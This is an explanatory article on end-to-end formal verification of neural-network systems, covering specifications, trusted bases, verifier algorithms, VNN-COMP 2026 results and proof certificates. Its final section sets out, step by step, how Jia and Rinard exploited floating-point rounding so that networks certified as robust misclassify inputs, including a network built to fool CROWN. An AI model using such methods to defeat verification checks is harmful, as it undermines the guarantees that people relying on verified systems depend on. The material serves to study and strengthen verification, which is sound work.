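# Formal verification of full-stack neural software: what it would take to verify a neural system end to end

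## What it means to verify a neural system end to end

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or system has a stated property. Engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code, and more recently to neural networks. A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the function fits a collection of examples. In a car or a medical device, the network is one component among many. Ordinary code prepares its inputs, a series of tools translates the network into instructions for a particular chip, and more ordinary code acts on its output. A proof about the network alone doesn't cover these other parts. Verifying the system end to end means proving a property of the whole path from raw input to final action.

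### Proofs, tests and specifications

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one, so it checks only that input. A formal proof shows, from the program's definition, that a property holds for every input in a stated set, which may be infinite. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa's review of 46 studies, defines formal methods broadly as rigorous mathematical methods that use logic to analyse a system's behaviour and provide guarantees about stated properties.

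The stated property comes from a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program or system must do. For a network f it usually pairs a condition P on the inputs with a condition Q on the outputs. Verification then means deciding whether

for all x: P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

An x that satisfies P while f(x) violates Q is a counterexample. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simple example in which f(x) = x, the inputs lie within 0.1 of 1, and the output must be at least 1. The input 0.99 is a counterexample, but a tester who tried only 1, 1.05 and 1.1 would miss it.

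A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true of the object it analysed, and complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) adds the practical requirement that a proof or a counterexample arrive in finite time. Urban (2024), in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, illustrates the difference between soundness and completeness with a shopping bill. Four items cost €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35, for a total of €14.20. Rounding each price up to a whole euro gives €16, which wrongly suggests that €15 is not enough. This method is sound because it never makes too little money look sufficient, but incomplete because it can raise false alarms. Rounding up to the next half euro gives exactly €15, which removes the false alarm. Many network verifiers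 work on the same principle, with ranges of values in place of rounded prices.

A verifier's proof applies only to the object it analysed. Most verifiers analyse the theoretical network, the function on real numbers computed without rounding. The deployed network is the one that actually runs, with its own number format, order of operations, libraries and hardware. Computers usually store non-integer numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits, and they round the result of each operation to a number they can store. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. A verifier has practical soundness if what it proves holds for the deployed network, rounding included.

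The distinction now appears in VNN-LIB, the field's common language for posing queries to network verifiers. Version 1.0 had no way to state which kind of number a query was about. Version 2.0, set out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), lets users declare the inputs and outputs to be of type "real". The solver may then treat the network as a function on real numbers, and the declaration makes explicit that the answer may be wrong for the program that runs.

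### What a proof takes on trust

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof's conclusion to hold in reality but that the proof does not itself establish. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) holds that every proof about a real-world artefact has a trusted base, and treats it as the main threat to the validity of any formal result.

The operating-system kernel seL4 has a machine-checked proof that reaches its C code and, on some processors, its binary code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must still be trusted: that about 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly and some 1,200 lines of boot code are correct, that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and that devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. Without the proof, a reader would have to trust many thousands of lines of code.

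Serious faults can remain in the parts of a system that its proofs don't cover, even when those parts are small. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, despite searching for more than eight months. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code between the verified part and the operating system, three in the verification tools and two in the specification material. One server's code assumed that a single system call would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when the network delivered only part of one. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the pattern is clear, and a recent case fits it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that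 testing a verified compression library with generated inputs exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the proof assistant used to verify the library.

The specification is also part of the trusted base. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved, with 49,280 proof obligations discharged. In one module, the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for deriving encryption keys. All the module's obligations were proved because none of them concerned that formula, and the error was found only when the program tried to exchange an encrypted packet with an independent implementation.

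Agents of this kind have made proofs much easier to produce, which makes the choice of what to prove more important. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) discusses OSS-Verify, in which Anthropic and the company Theorem applied agent-written proofs to 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. Each theorem states that an existing test program never crashes on any input below 64 megabytes. Lim and colleagues construct a library whose test program reads from a data stream once. The proof succeeds, yet any legitimate client that reads twice can trigger an out-of-bounds memory access. They conclude that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove to what to prove. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), human reviewers similarly still have to judge, after the proof is done, whether the formal specification is right, whether the properties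 are the right ones for the code, and what the results assume without proof. Cryptographic code has published standards to compare against, but a network that recognises pedestrians does not.

### The layers of the stack

To build a neural network, developers first collect examples, clean and label them, and pass the resulting dataset to a training program. Mislabelled or duplicated records raise no error message, so Urban describes the bugs at this stage as "insidious silent bugs". The dataset is also the best available description of the inputs the system will receive in use. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the set of realistic inputs usually has no exact mathematical definition, so specifications approximate it by small regions around known examples.

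Preprocessing turns a raw input, such as a camera frame or a sensor reading, into the list of numbers that the network accepts. It resizes images, rescales measurements and encodes categories. If the deployed version differs from the one used in training, the network can receive numbers outside the range it was built for. Encoding can also lead a verifier to consider meaningless inputs. For example, a yes-or-no input may be encoded as 0.0 or 1.0. Verifiers commonly allow any value from 0 to 1 instead, because analysing separate values takes more computation, but this includes values like 0.97 that represent neither yes nor no. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between meaningful inputs and vectors of numbers the embedding gap.

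Training produces the weights from the dataset. Random starting values, the order of the examples and parallel hardware all affect the result. One study that Cordeiro and colleagues cite found a 2.9% difference in accuracy when the same training run was repeated on different platforms. A proof about the finished weights does not depend on how training produced them, but if the desired property is false for those weights, it cannot be proved.

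Next, an exporter writes the trained model as a computation graph, a set of connected basic operations that compilers and verifiers can both read. The usual format is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of what each operation computes. Its documentation describes convolution, a common operation in image networks, in a single sentence and refers readers to other software for some details. A working group began work on a precise definition for a subset of ONNX in 2024, but Roy and colleagues report that it has announced no release date. In the meantime, an exporter, a verifier and a compiler can each interpret the same graph slightly differently.

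The compiler turns the graph into a program for a particular chip. It may merge layers, reorder arithmetic or apply quantisation, which stores and computes the numbers in fewer bits. A compiler bug changes the function, and even a correct compiler can change the rounding. The compiled program calls kernels, which are routines for heavy arithmetic such as matrix multiplication and are unrelated to operating-system kernels like seL4. Different algorithms for the same convolution round differently, and Cordeiro and colleagues cite a report that the choice among them on graphics processors can vary from run to run.

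At the lowest layers, the operating system loads the program and gives it memory, and the hardware executes it. A faulty driver or a cosmic ray can corrupt the weights even if every earlier step was correct. seL4 states that some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and that engineers have to validate them by means other than proof.

The neural network outputs a list of numbers, which the surrounding system converts into an action, such as a steering command, a drug dose, or a label on a screen. The conversion code may confuse units or read the wrong entry of the list. In a closed loop, where the action changes the physical situation that the sensors measure next, outputs that are acceptable at each step may still lead to an unsafe state after many steps.

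### The end-to-end claim

Write s for a raw input and A for the set of admissible raw inputs. Let pre be the preprocessing, r the deployed network, post the code that turns its output into an action, and Spec the specification of the whole system. The end-to-end claim is

for every s in A: Spec(s, post(r(pre(s)))).

Data and training do not appear in this formula because r already contains their result as fixed weights. They still affect the choice of A and Spec, which someone has to base on knowledge of what the system will encounter.

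Nobody proves such a statement in one piece. The usual plan gives each layer a contract, a statement of what the component may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. Let f be the theoretical network, P a set of network inputs and Q a set of safe outputs. Four contracts are enough:

- Preprocessing: if s is in A, then pre(s) is in P.
- Network: if x is in P, then f(x) is in Q.
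- Deployment: if x is in P, then r(x) differs from f(x) by at most ε.
- Action: if s is in A and y lies within ε of some point of Q, then Spec(s, post(y)) holds.

For any s in A, the preprocessing contract places x = pre(s) in P, so the network contract places f(x) in Q. By the deployment contract, r(x) lies within ε of f(x), and the action contract then gives Spec(s, post(r(x))). Since s was arbitrary, the claim follows. The deployment contract can itself be a chain of contracts. If export shifts the output by at most ε₁, compilation by at most ε₂, and kernels and hardware by at most ε₃, then the deployment contract holds with ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

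The argument fails if any link is missing. If the deployed preprocessing delivers pixel values from 0 to 255 while P requires values from 0 to 1, the network contract is still true, but it doesn't apply to most of the inputs the network receives. Without the deployment contract, r could be any function, however strong the proof about f.

Contracts proved separately can also fail to match. Erbsen argues in the 2023 doctoral thesis *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components* that unrelated proofs of neighbouring components leave room for bugs in their interaction. The proposed remedy is to prove both sides of every interface against the same statement, then derive one theorem that does not mention the internal interfaces. If P is wrong, either one of the neighbouring proofs will fail or the error does not invalidate the final theorem. The trusted base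 therefore still includes A and Spec, but not the internal contracts.

Ordinary software has shown that this can work. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, put an application, its drivers, a compiler and a processor design into one proof assistant as a single mathematical object, and proved that the whole functions correctly. There was no neural network in it. For systems with one, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, split the work in a similar way. A solver shows that the network N has a property ψ, and a proof assistant shows that any controller with ψ keeps the system safe:

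ψ(N), and for all f: ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))),

where S is the conventional software, W the physical world and Φ the safety property. In their running example Φ says that a car in a crosswind never leaves the road. The second half never looks inside the network, which makes it manageable by hand. The proof assistant does not check the solver's result, though, so the solver and the tool that connects the two stay in the trusted base.

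### The links that were missing

Cordeiro and colleagues surveyed the field as it stood at the start of 2025 and found two pipelines, one for training networks towards a property and one for verifying them, with weak connections in three places. First, the property that training optimises can differ from the property that the verifier checks, even for a simple property like robustness, which requires that small changes to an input cause only small changes in the output. Second, the verifier works on the exported graph, and most publications assume that the guarantee also holds for the original program. Attacks on verified networks exploit this gap. Third, language support for connecting the network to the larger system around it was only beginning.

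They compared eight tools on five criteria: rigorous semantics, handling of the embedding gap, handling of the implementation gap, checkable proof certificates and support for training. No tool met all five, and some of the leading verifiers met none. They argue for better programming languages, but one can accept that these problems exist without being sure that better languages would solve them. Some links have since become stronger. VNN-LIB 2.0 gives the specification language a formal meaning, the work by Daggitt and colleagues joins network proofs to system proofs, and TorchLean is an attempt to bring several layers into one proof assistant. Newcomb and Ochoa's February 2026 review still found weak integration with training and little validation in real settings.

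### A small example network

The later discussion needs a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. Its only non-linear ingredient is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. The network computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = 1.5 − h1 − h2

and the required property is y > 0 for all permitted inputs. In the notation above, P is the unit square and Q is the set of positive numbers. For x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.6 the hidden values are h1 = 0.2 and h2 = 0.4, so y = 0.9. That is one passed test, with infinitely many inputs to go.

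Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim for real systems, each on different layers.

| Kind of evidence | Layers it concerns | Part of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Solver proofs | Trained network as a function on real numbers | Network contract |
| Attack experiments | Number formats, compilers, kernels | Deployment contract |
| Trials of program verifiers | Network code and mathematical libraries | Deployment contract |
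| Compiler and kernel proofs | Compilers, kernels | Deployment contract |
| Bug studies | Data, preprocessing, training code | Preprocessing contract, choice of A |
| Joined proofs | Several adjacent layers | Fit between contracts |
| Case studies of controllers | Network and surrounding physical system | Action contract |
| Expert surveys and case reports | Software and hardware beneath large models | Deployment contract |
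| Arguments about limits | Specification and physical world | A and Spec |

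## Solver proofs about the network as a mathematical function

The network contract requires f(x) to lie in Q for every x in P. Neural network verifiers try to prove such statements automatically, usually for the theoretical network. Most take P to be a box, which sets a minimum and maximum value for each input, and reason about whole sets of points instead of running the network on each one. The methods differ mainly in how much precision they give up for speed.

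### Writing the question down

A verifier usually reads two files. One holds the network as an ONNX computation graph, and the other holds the property in VNN-LIB. By convention the VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. For the small example network it would contain the conditions

0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, y ≤ 0.

If no point satisfies all the constraints, the correct answer is "unsat" (unsatisfiable), and y > 0 holds on the whole square. If the verifier finds a point that satisfies them, it answers "sat" and should return the point so that anyone can check it by running the network.

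VNN-LIB 1.0 could not relate outputs to inputs or express a sine, so some benchmark designers changed the network instead. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. A benchmark for an aircraft taxiing controller added a connection that copies the network's inputs to its output, and one for power grids built the check of the physical constraints into the network. These workarounds put part of the specification in the ONNX file, where a mistake in it is easy to overlook. Version 2.0 removes much of the need for them and can also state properties of several networks at once. Every benchmark in the competition's main track now has a 2.0 version, although tools fell back on 1.0 when they met constructs they did not support.

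### Exact encodings

The most direct method turns the whole network into constraints. In the example, the values that enter the two ReLUs are z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x1 + x2 − 1. The query consists of these two equations, the equation y = 1.5 − h1 − h2, the bounds on x1, x2 and y, and the conditions h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2). Everything except the two ReLU conditions is linear. Linear constraints are easy to handle because the standard simplex algorithm either finds a solution or shows that none exists.

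SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers combine a solver for one kind of arithmetic with a search through logical cases. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, describes how this works in Marabou, a widely used verifier. Marabou first sets the ReLU conditions aside and gives the linear part to simplex. If the linear part has no solution, neither does the full query, and the property holds. If simplex returns a solution, Marabou checks whether it also satisfies the ReLU conditions. If it does, the solution is a counterexample. Otherwise Marabou picks a ReLU and splits the query in two, one with z ≤ 0 and h = 0, the other with z ≥ 0 and h = z, and treats each new query in the same way. In the example, simplex might return x1 = x2 = 1 with h1 = h2 = 1 and y = −0.5. But z1 is 0 at that point, so h1 should be 0 too,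 and Marabou would split on h1.

Mixed-integer programming puts the same choice into a variable a that may only be 0 or 1. Suppose z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

then force h = 0 when a = 0 and h = z when a = 1, so they describe the ReLU exactly. An optimiser searches for the smallest y that satisfies all the constraints, and the property holds if this minimum is positive. Both encodings are complete in principle. Their weakness is the number of cases, since k undecided ReLUs allow up to 2^k combinations of signs.

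### Bounds instead of cases

Bound propagation avoids the cases by computing ranges. In its simplest form, interval arithmetic, each layer's ranges follow from those of the layer before. Both z1 and z2 lie in [−1, 1], so h1 and h2 lie in [0, 1], and

1.5 − 1 − 1 ≤ y ≤ 1.5 − 0 − 0.

The resulting bound, y ≥ −0.5, is true but doesn't settle whether y > 0. For y to reach −0.5, both hidden values would have to be 1 at once, but the first is 1 only at (1, 0) and the second only at (1, 1). Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it doesn't track that both values depend on the same x1 and x2.

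Linear relaxation keeps some of this information by bounding each hidden value with a linear function of the inputs. Between l and u the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, which gives

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1 the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2. Applying it to both units gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x1 + x2)/2 = x1 + 0.5,

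so y ≥ 1 − x1 ≥ 0. The two x2 terms cancel, which could not happen with plain intervals. The bound is much better and still fails, by the smallest possible margin, because the property requires y to be strictly positive.

CROWN and its successors carry out this calculation for large networks. They work backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a line above or below it, depending on the sign of the ReLU's coefficient. The line below can be αz for any α between 0 and 1, and α-CROWN tunes these slopes to improve the final bound. Tuning wouldn't help in the example, because a lower bound on y uses only the upper lines. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, so the calculation runs fast on graphics processors.

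If the optimiser may choose any a between 0 and 1, the mixed-integer encoding's constraints on h reduce to the same line as the relaxation. With these ranges for z1 and z2, no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can prove a tighter bound than y ≥ 0. At the corner (1, 0), for instance, the line allows h2 to be 0.5, although its true value is 0.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the two ideas by first computing a bound that is quick to compute, then splitting into cases only where that bound is too weak. In the example, a first split on the sign of z1 gives two branches.

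- If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0. Since h2 is at most 1, y ≥ 0.5, and this branch needs no further work.
- If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 − x2 exactly. With the line for h2, y ≥ 1.5 − 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, which is still 0 at the corner (1, 0).

The second branch therefore needs another split, on the sign of z2. If z2 ≤ 0, then y = 1.5 − x1 + x2, which is at least 0.5. If z2 ≥ 0, then y = 2.5 − 2·x1, which is also at least 0.5. Every point of the square falls into one of these cases, so the property holds. The corner (1, 0) gives y = 0.5, so 0.5 is the exact minimum.

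The proof needed three final cases instead of four because the first branch closed early. With hundreds of undecided ReLUs, closing branches early determines whether a proof takes seconds or never finishes. The verifier α,β-CROWN builds on this scheme. Its β part carries the conditions from earlier splits (such as z1 ≥ 0) into the bound calculation. It also tightens the bounds with further constraints called cutting planes. Some tools split the input box instead, which works well when the network has few inputs.

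### Why the worst case is hard

No known method is fast on every ReLU network, because finding a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it, so a fast method for finding counterexamples would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

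The standard argument translates 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". If inputs a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false, then ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. An output that starts at 1 and subtracts one such term per clause equals 1 exactly when every clause is true. Because inputs may also take values between 0 and 1, a second output adds up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over all inputs, which is zero only if each input is exactly 0 or 1. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. The problem is also no harder than NP, because someone who knows the sign of every ReLU's input at a counterexample can confirm it quickly with linear programming.

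The theorem is about the worst case, and typical cases can be much easier. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. In 2026, four tools solved all of them.

### What the tools can do in 2026

VNN-COMP runs every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and an incorrect answer loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. In July 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 problems on 467 networks.

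The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and received no penalties for incorrect answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, was third with 2,679.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
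|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | A drone controller is stable | 80 | 80 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence keep its class | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes keep the class | 200 | 123 |
| NN4Sys | 33,000–37 million | Error bounds and monotonicity in database and video software | 194 | 194 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | Small pixel changes keep the class | 45 | 36 |
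| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes keep the class | 200 | 160 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels keep the class | 18 | 18 |

Almost a third of the problems come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny, and without those problems the overall figure drops from 94% to 91%. The 80% on CIFAR-100 understates how often the method succeeds, because the benchmark's makers removed every problem that plain CROWN could already prove. All 36 answers on traffic signs were counterexamples, and no tool proved any property of those networks.

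A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples, tries CROWN and α-CROWN once, and then stops. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. Most of the remaining proofs seem to need branch and bound or something like it.

Several benchmarks also simplify the system they come from, so a proof about the simplified network doesn't carry over to the original. The original NN4Sys database index uses a tree of small networks, but verifiers handle the switching between them badly, so the benchmark uses a single larger network instead. An object-detection benchmark replaces the main part of the YOLO detector with a much smaller one.

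### Wrong answers in the competition

The organisers counted 1,135 answers as incorrect, from eight of the 13 tools. Agate, an unfinished tool with a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, gave 955 of them. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, and α,β-CROWN one. These figures include answers with missing counterexamples, so they overstate the number of false claims.

They may also understate the number of unsupported proofs. The organisers accept an "unsat" answer unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples many inputs, improves the most promising ones and answers "unsat" if none violates the property. Its author describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, yet the organisers credited it with 204 of them. Two other tools can fall back on a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees. A point in the competition is therefore weaker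 evidence than a checked proof.

Earlier editions of the competition let a counterexample miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly found a counterexample to a slightly relaxed one. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its conditions exactly, and a fixed version of ONNX Runtime computes the output. If that output meets the output conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. The reference output is itself rounded, so Ladner and colleagues accept that very close cases can still depend on the machine.

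### What limits scale

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built 225 problems whose answers they knew in advance and ran five verifiers on them. In one family, the first layers map the whole input box to a single point, so the later layers, of which there are up to 50, receive only one possible input. Four verifiers solved all of these problems in about four to six seconds on average, and the fifth could not read the networks.

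The small example shows why another family of problems is hard. In these problems, the ReLUs come in pairs whose inputs always add up to the same positive number, so they can never both be negative. A method that relaxes each ReLU separately still allows both outputs to be zero. PyRAT proved all 14 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT six, and Marabou two.

Troxell and colleagues also measured which factors correlate with timeouts. They estimated how close each network comes to violating the property, how loose its interval bounds are, what share of its units can switch sign within the box, how many linear pieces the function has there, and how many input directions affect the result. In an older benchmark of handwritten digits, the last 16 problems had interval bounds several orders of magnitude looser than the rest. The factors also interact, since a large share of units that could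 switch sign had little effect on timeouts when only a few input directions mattered. These are correlations over a few hundred problems, but they are consistent with how the algorithms work.

Developers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this somewhat reduces its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen's benchmark for VNN-COMP 2026 uses such networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% were classified correctly and would remain so if pixels changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but α,β-CROWN completed this proof for only 60.3% of the images and reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14.3%. For changes of up to 8/255, accuracy was below 58%.

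### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are harder to bound because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and then applies softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have two or three layers and about 60% accuracy, and they replace one of the usual normalisation steps with one that is easier to bound. The property being verified allows each pixel to change by up to 1/255.

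The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on these networks, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may have a better method, but the benchmark's creators warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers because they removed nearly all the problems with counterexamples. ACT also had ten penalised answers on other benchmarks. Without certificates, a reader can't tell whether the additional 77 proofs are sound.

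Troxell and colleagues tested verifiers on single attention modules with sequences of up to 32 tokens, the units of a transformer's input. Three verifiers proved all 17 problems with ordinary softmax attention, and two proved all 18 with a simpler linear form. The other tools did not support these operations. This is useful progress on components, but it is still very far from verifying a language model.

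*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy, over all possible inputs, of small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. The simplest proof runs the model on every input, but with 64 possible numbers and K = 4 there are nearly 17 million inputs, and each extra position multiplies this by 64. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the model works, for example that it attends more to larger numbers, and then bound whatever this explanation leaves out. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of the weights with no recognisable structure. A proof has to use a worst-case bound for each such part, and the resulting errors compound.

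### Checking a verifier's answer

A counterexample is easy to check, but accepting an "unsat" answer means trusting a large program that may have bugs. Most of the fast tools also compute their bounds in floating point, which introduces rounding errors. Desmartin and colleagues consider it close to infeasible to prove a whole verifier correct. The alternative is for the verifier to produce a certificate with each answer.

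Marabou's certificate relies on the Farkas lemma, a classical result about linear constraints. For a system of equations Ax = 0 with bounds l ≤ x ≤ u, either a solution exists or there is a list of multipliers w, one per equation, such that the weighted sum wᵀAx is negative for every x within the bounds. Any solution would make that sum zero, so the multipliers prove that none exists. Checking w takes only multiplication and addition, even though finding it may take a long search.

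The example shows what such a certificate contains. The query asks for a point with y ≤ 0, and branch and bound left three cases. In each, adding suitable multiples of the equations leaves one short equation that the bounds contradict:

- If z1 ≤ 0, the equations give y + h2 = 1.5, but y ≤ 0 and h2 ≤ 1 make the left side at most 1.
- If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, they give y + x1 − x2 = 1.5, and the left side is again at most 1.
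- If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, they give y + 2·x1 = 2.5, and the left side is at most 2.

The full certificate is a tree. Each inner node records a split, and each leaf holds the multipliers for its case. An earlier checker for these trees was written in C++, used floating-point arithmetic, and had not been proven correct. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language and proof assistant that computes with exact numbers. At each inner node, the new checker confirms that the split belongs to a ReLU in the query and updates the bounds. At each leaf, it checks the multipliers.

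They also proved in Imandra that if the checker accepts a tree, the query has no solution. The proof is by induction on the tree. At a leaf, the Farkas lemma rules out a solution. At an inner node, any solution of the query must solve one of the two branches, because every number is at most zero or at least zero. So if neither branch has a solution, the query has none.

In a trial on two small networks, with 137 and 32 ReLUs, the new checker accepted all 456 certificates it received. Marabou took an average of 5.4 and 5.6 seconds per query, and checking took a further 24.6 and 26.7 seconds. The C++ checker took at most 0.03 seconds, so exact arithmetic and a proof of correctness make checking much slower, though the new checker's developers expect better data structures to speed it up. The trial excluded certificates larger than 5 megabytes and ran with some of Marabou's optimisations switched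 off. The theorem concerns the query as a list of equations and bounds, so the code that produces this list from an ONNX file must still be trusted, as must Imandra itself.

Other researchers are working on certificates for more verifiers and on checking those certificates in Lean. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, but its organisers describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

### Tests with known answers

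Without certificates, the best check on a verifier is to run it on problems whose answers are already known. Competition benchmarks mostly lack known answers, so Troxell and colleagues constructed 225 problems in which the property is meant to hold. Any reported counterexample is therefore an error. Marabou reported five, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN reported none, but left 65 and 32 problems unproved, respectively. In 40 of its 65 cases, PyRAT stopped with an error or did not support the network.

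Many of the false claims came from numerical tolerances. For one family, the researchers used mixed-integer programming to compute the exact distance from an image to the nearest counterexample, and then asked about a box 0.999 times that size. The counterexample lies just outside this box, so a solver that accepts slightly violated constraints can wrongly report one inside it. This error makes a safe network look unsafe, which is inconvenient but seldom dangerous.

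A more serious error appeared when they made the box slightly too large, so that a counterexample did exist. One popular verifier, which they do not name, sometimes reported that the property held. A classifier with ten classes fails if any of the nine wrong classes can win, so the verifier may return "unsat" only if it has ruled out all nine. A preliminary step using mixed-integer programming instead returned the result for the last class it examined. If an earlier class could win and the last could not, the verifier reported that an unsafe network was safe. The developers have since corrected the code. A certificate checker that started from the full query would have rejected that result, since no valid certificate for it can exist.

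Some of the known answers are more certain than others. A short mathematical argument establishes the answers for most families. For the 31 problems based on exact distances, the answers depend on an optimiser that also works with tolerances, and some of the boxes in these problems come within 0.01% of the computed limit. For another 22, which use polynomials in place of ReLUs, the researchers searched for a counterexample from 50 random starting points and kept the problem if they found none, which is good evidence that the property holds but not a proof.

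## Experiments in which verified networks fail when deployed

If the theoretical network f satisfies a property by only a tiny margin, rounding can make the property false for the deployed network r. To find out how much this matters, researchers attacked verified networks. They first searched for inputs on which rounding made the property fail, and later built networks designed to exploit the difference between f and r.

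### The first attacks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained image classifiers to be robust and then attacked them. They targeted MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, which had to prove that small pixel changes would not change the predicted class. On a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel could change by up to 0.1 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and by up to 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The attacker could choose inputs but couldn't change the weights.

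Most test images don't work for such an attack because the network classifies them with a margin far larger than any rounding error. Jia and Rinard needed an image for which the proof barely succeeds, and they found one in three steps.

1. They darkened a test image until the verifier still called the network robust around it, but no longer did so at a brightness about 10⁻⁷ lower.
2. They used the verifier to find the worst image in the permitted region around the darkened one, where the correct class was ahead by almost nothing.
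3. They made random pixel changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to this worst image and kept the ones that reduced the lead, until the real program chose another class.

Suitable starting images exist because the smallest lead within the permitted region changes continuously as the central image changes. This lead is positive around a robustly classified image and negative around an image of another class, so for any small enough positive value, some image between the two has that smallest lead. The third step works because a change that barely affects the output in real arithmetic still alters many individual roundings, which makes the computed output vary almost at random.

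The experiment covered 32 images from each of two collections and five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. In 82 of the 320 combinations, the search found an image that the program misclassified even though the verifier had ruled out such an error. The Winograd algorithm, which is fast but introduces more rounding error, accounted for 32 of the 82. In many of the other 238 combinations, the verifier ran out of time before the search got close enough to the boundary.

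CROWN, the bound-propagation method, did better. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose for a proof that close to the boundary. This looseness no longer prevents false proofs if the attacker can also choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network with a hidden unit u whose exact value before the ReLU never exceeds zero in the permitted region. The final decision compares u with 10⁻⁷, so a rounding error that lifts u above that value changes the class. CROWN certified the network, but all five PyTorch implementations misclassified some permitted input.

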